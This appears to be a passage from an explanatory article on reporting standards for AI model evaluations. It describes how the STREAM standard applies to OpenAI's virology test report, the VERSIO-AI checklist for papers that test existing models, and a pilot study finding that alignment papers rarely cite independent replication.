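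| Part of STREAM | One of its questions | OpenAI's report on the virology test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What result would suggest a dangerous capability? | A score above 31%, roughly that of the top fifth of experts |
| Test construction | How many questions are there, and how does scoring work? | 322 questions, with credit only for selecting every true statement and no false one |
| Elicitation | Which safety measures were active? | Astra could refuse, so OpenAI also gives a score that counts refusals as successes |
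| Performance | What did the model score? | 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted |
| Baseline | Who were the human participants, and how did they do? | 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1% |
| Interpretation | What does the developer conclude, and from which results? | High, because three of four tests exceeded their warning levels |

STREAM also asks questions that are harder for a developer to answer. It asks what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, whether the developer wrote that down beforehand, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether staff disagreed about the results. These details would help outsiders tell a considered judgement from a rushed one. If some information is too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends giving it to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the report.

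STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the developer's judgement. A company could answer every question about a test unrelated to how people actually make weapons. Even complete disclosure may not let others repeat a result, because developers often test private versions of a model with private scaffolds. The standard began with chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. A cybersecurity version might have required OpenAI to say how many hardened targets its experts tried.

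Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test an existing model on a practical task. Medical journals already have standards for clinical trials and prediction models that use AI, but these don't cover the most common kind of study, in which researchers give a named model a set of questions and report how it did. Authors can use VERSIO-AI, alone or with an existing standard, to report the setup details that such papers tend to omit.

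The checklist needs other people's help to work. Gringras and Salahshoor want editors and reviewers to enforce it, and funders to make grants conditional on disclosure. They also want funders to provide access to models, which may be the most useful suggestion, since a researcher who can't afford a frontier model will still test a cheaper one after filling in the checklist. Readers can use the checklist to see that a paper doesn't mention the reasoning setting, but someone has to run the trial again to find out whether a different setting would have changed the result.

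Independent checks of findings seem to be rare in AI safety research. In a small pilot study with one person doing the coding, Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate of how many papers cite such checks, but even the upper end of the confidence interval is under 28%. Authors seem willing to describe the weaknesses of their work, so a checklist may get them to describe more, but it won't provide a second team to test their claims.
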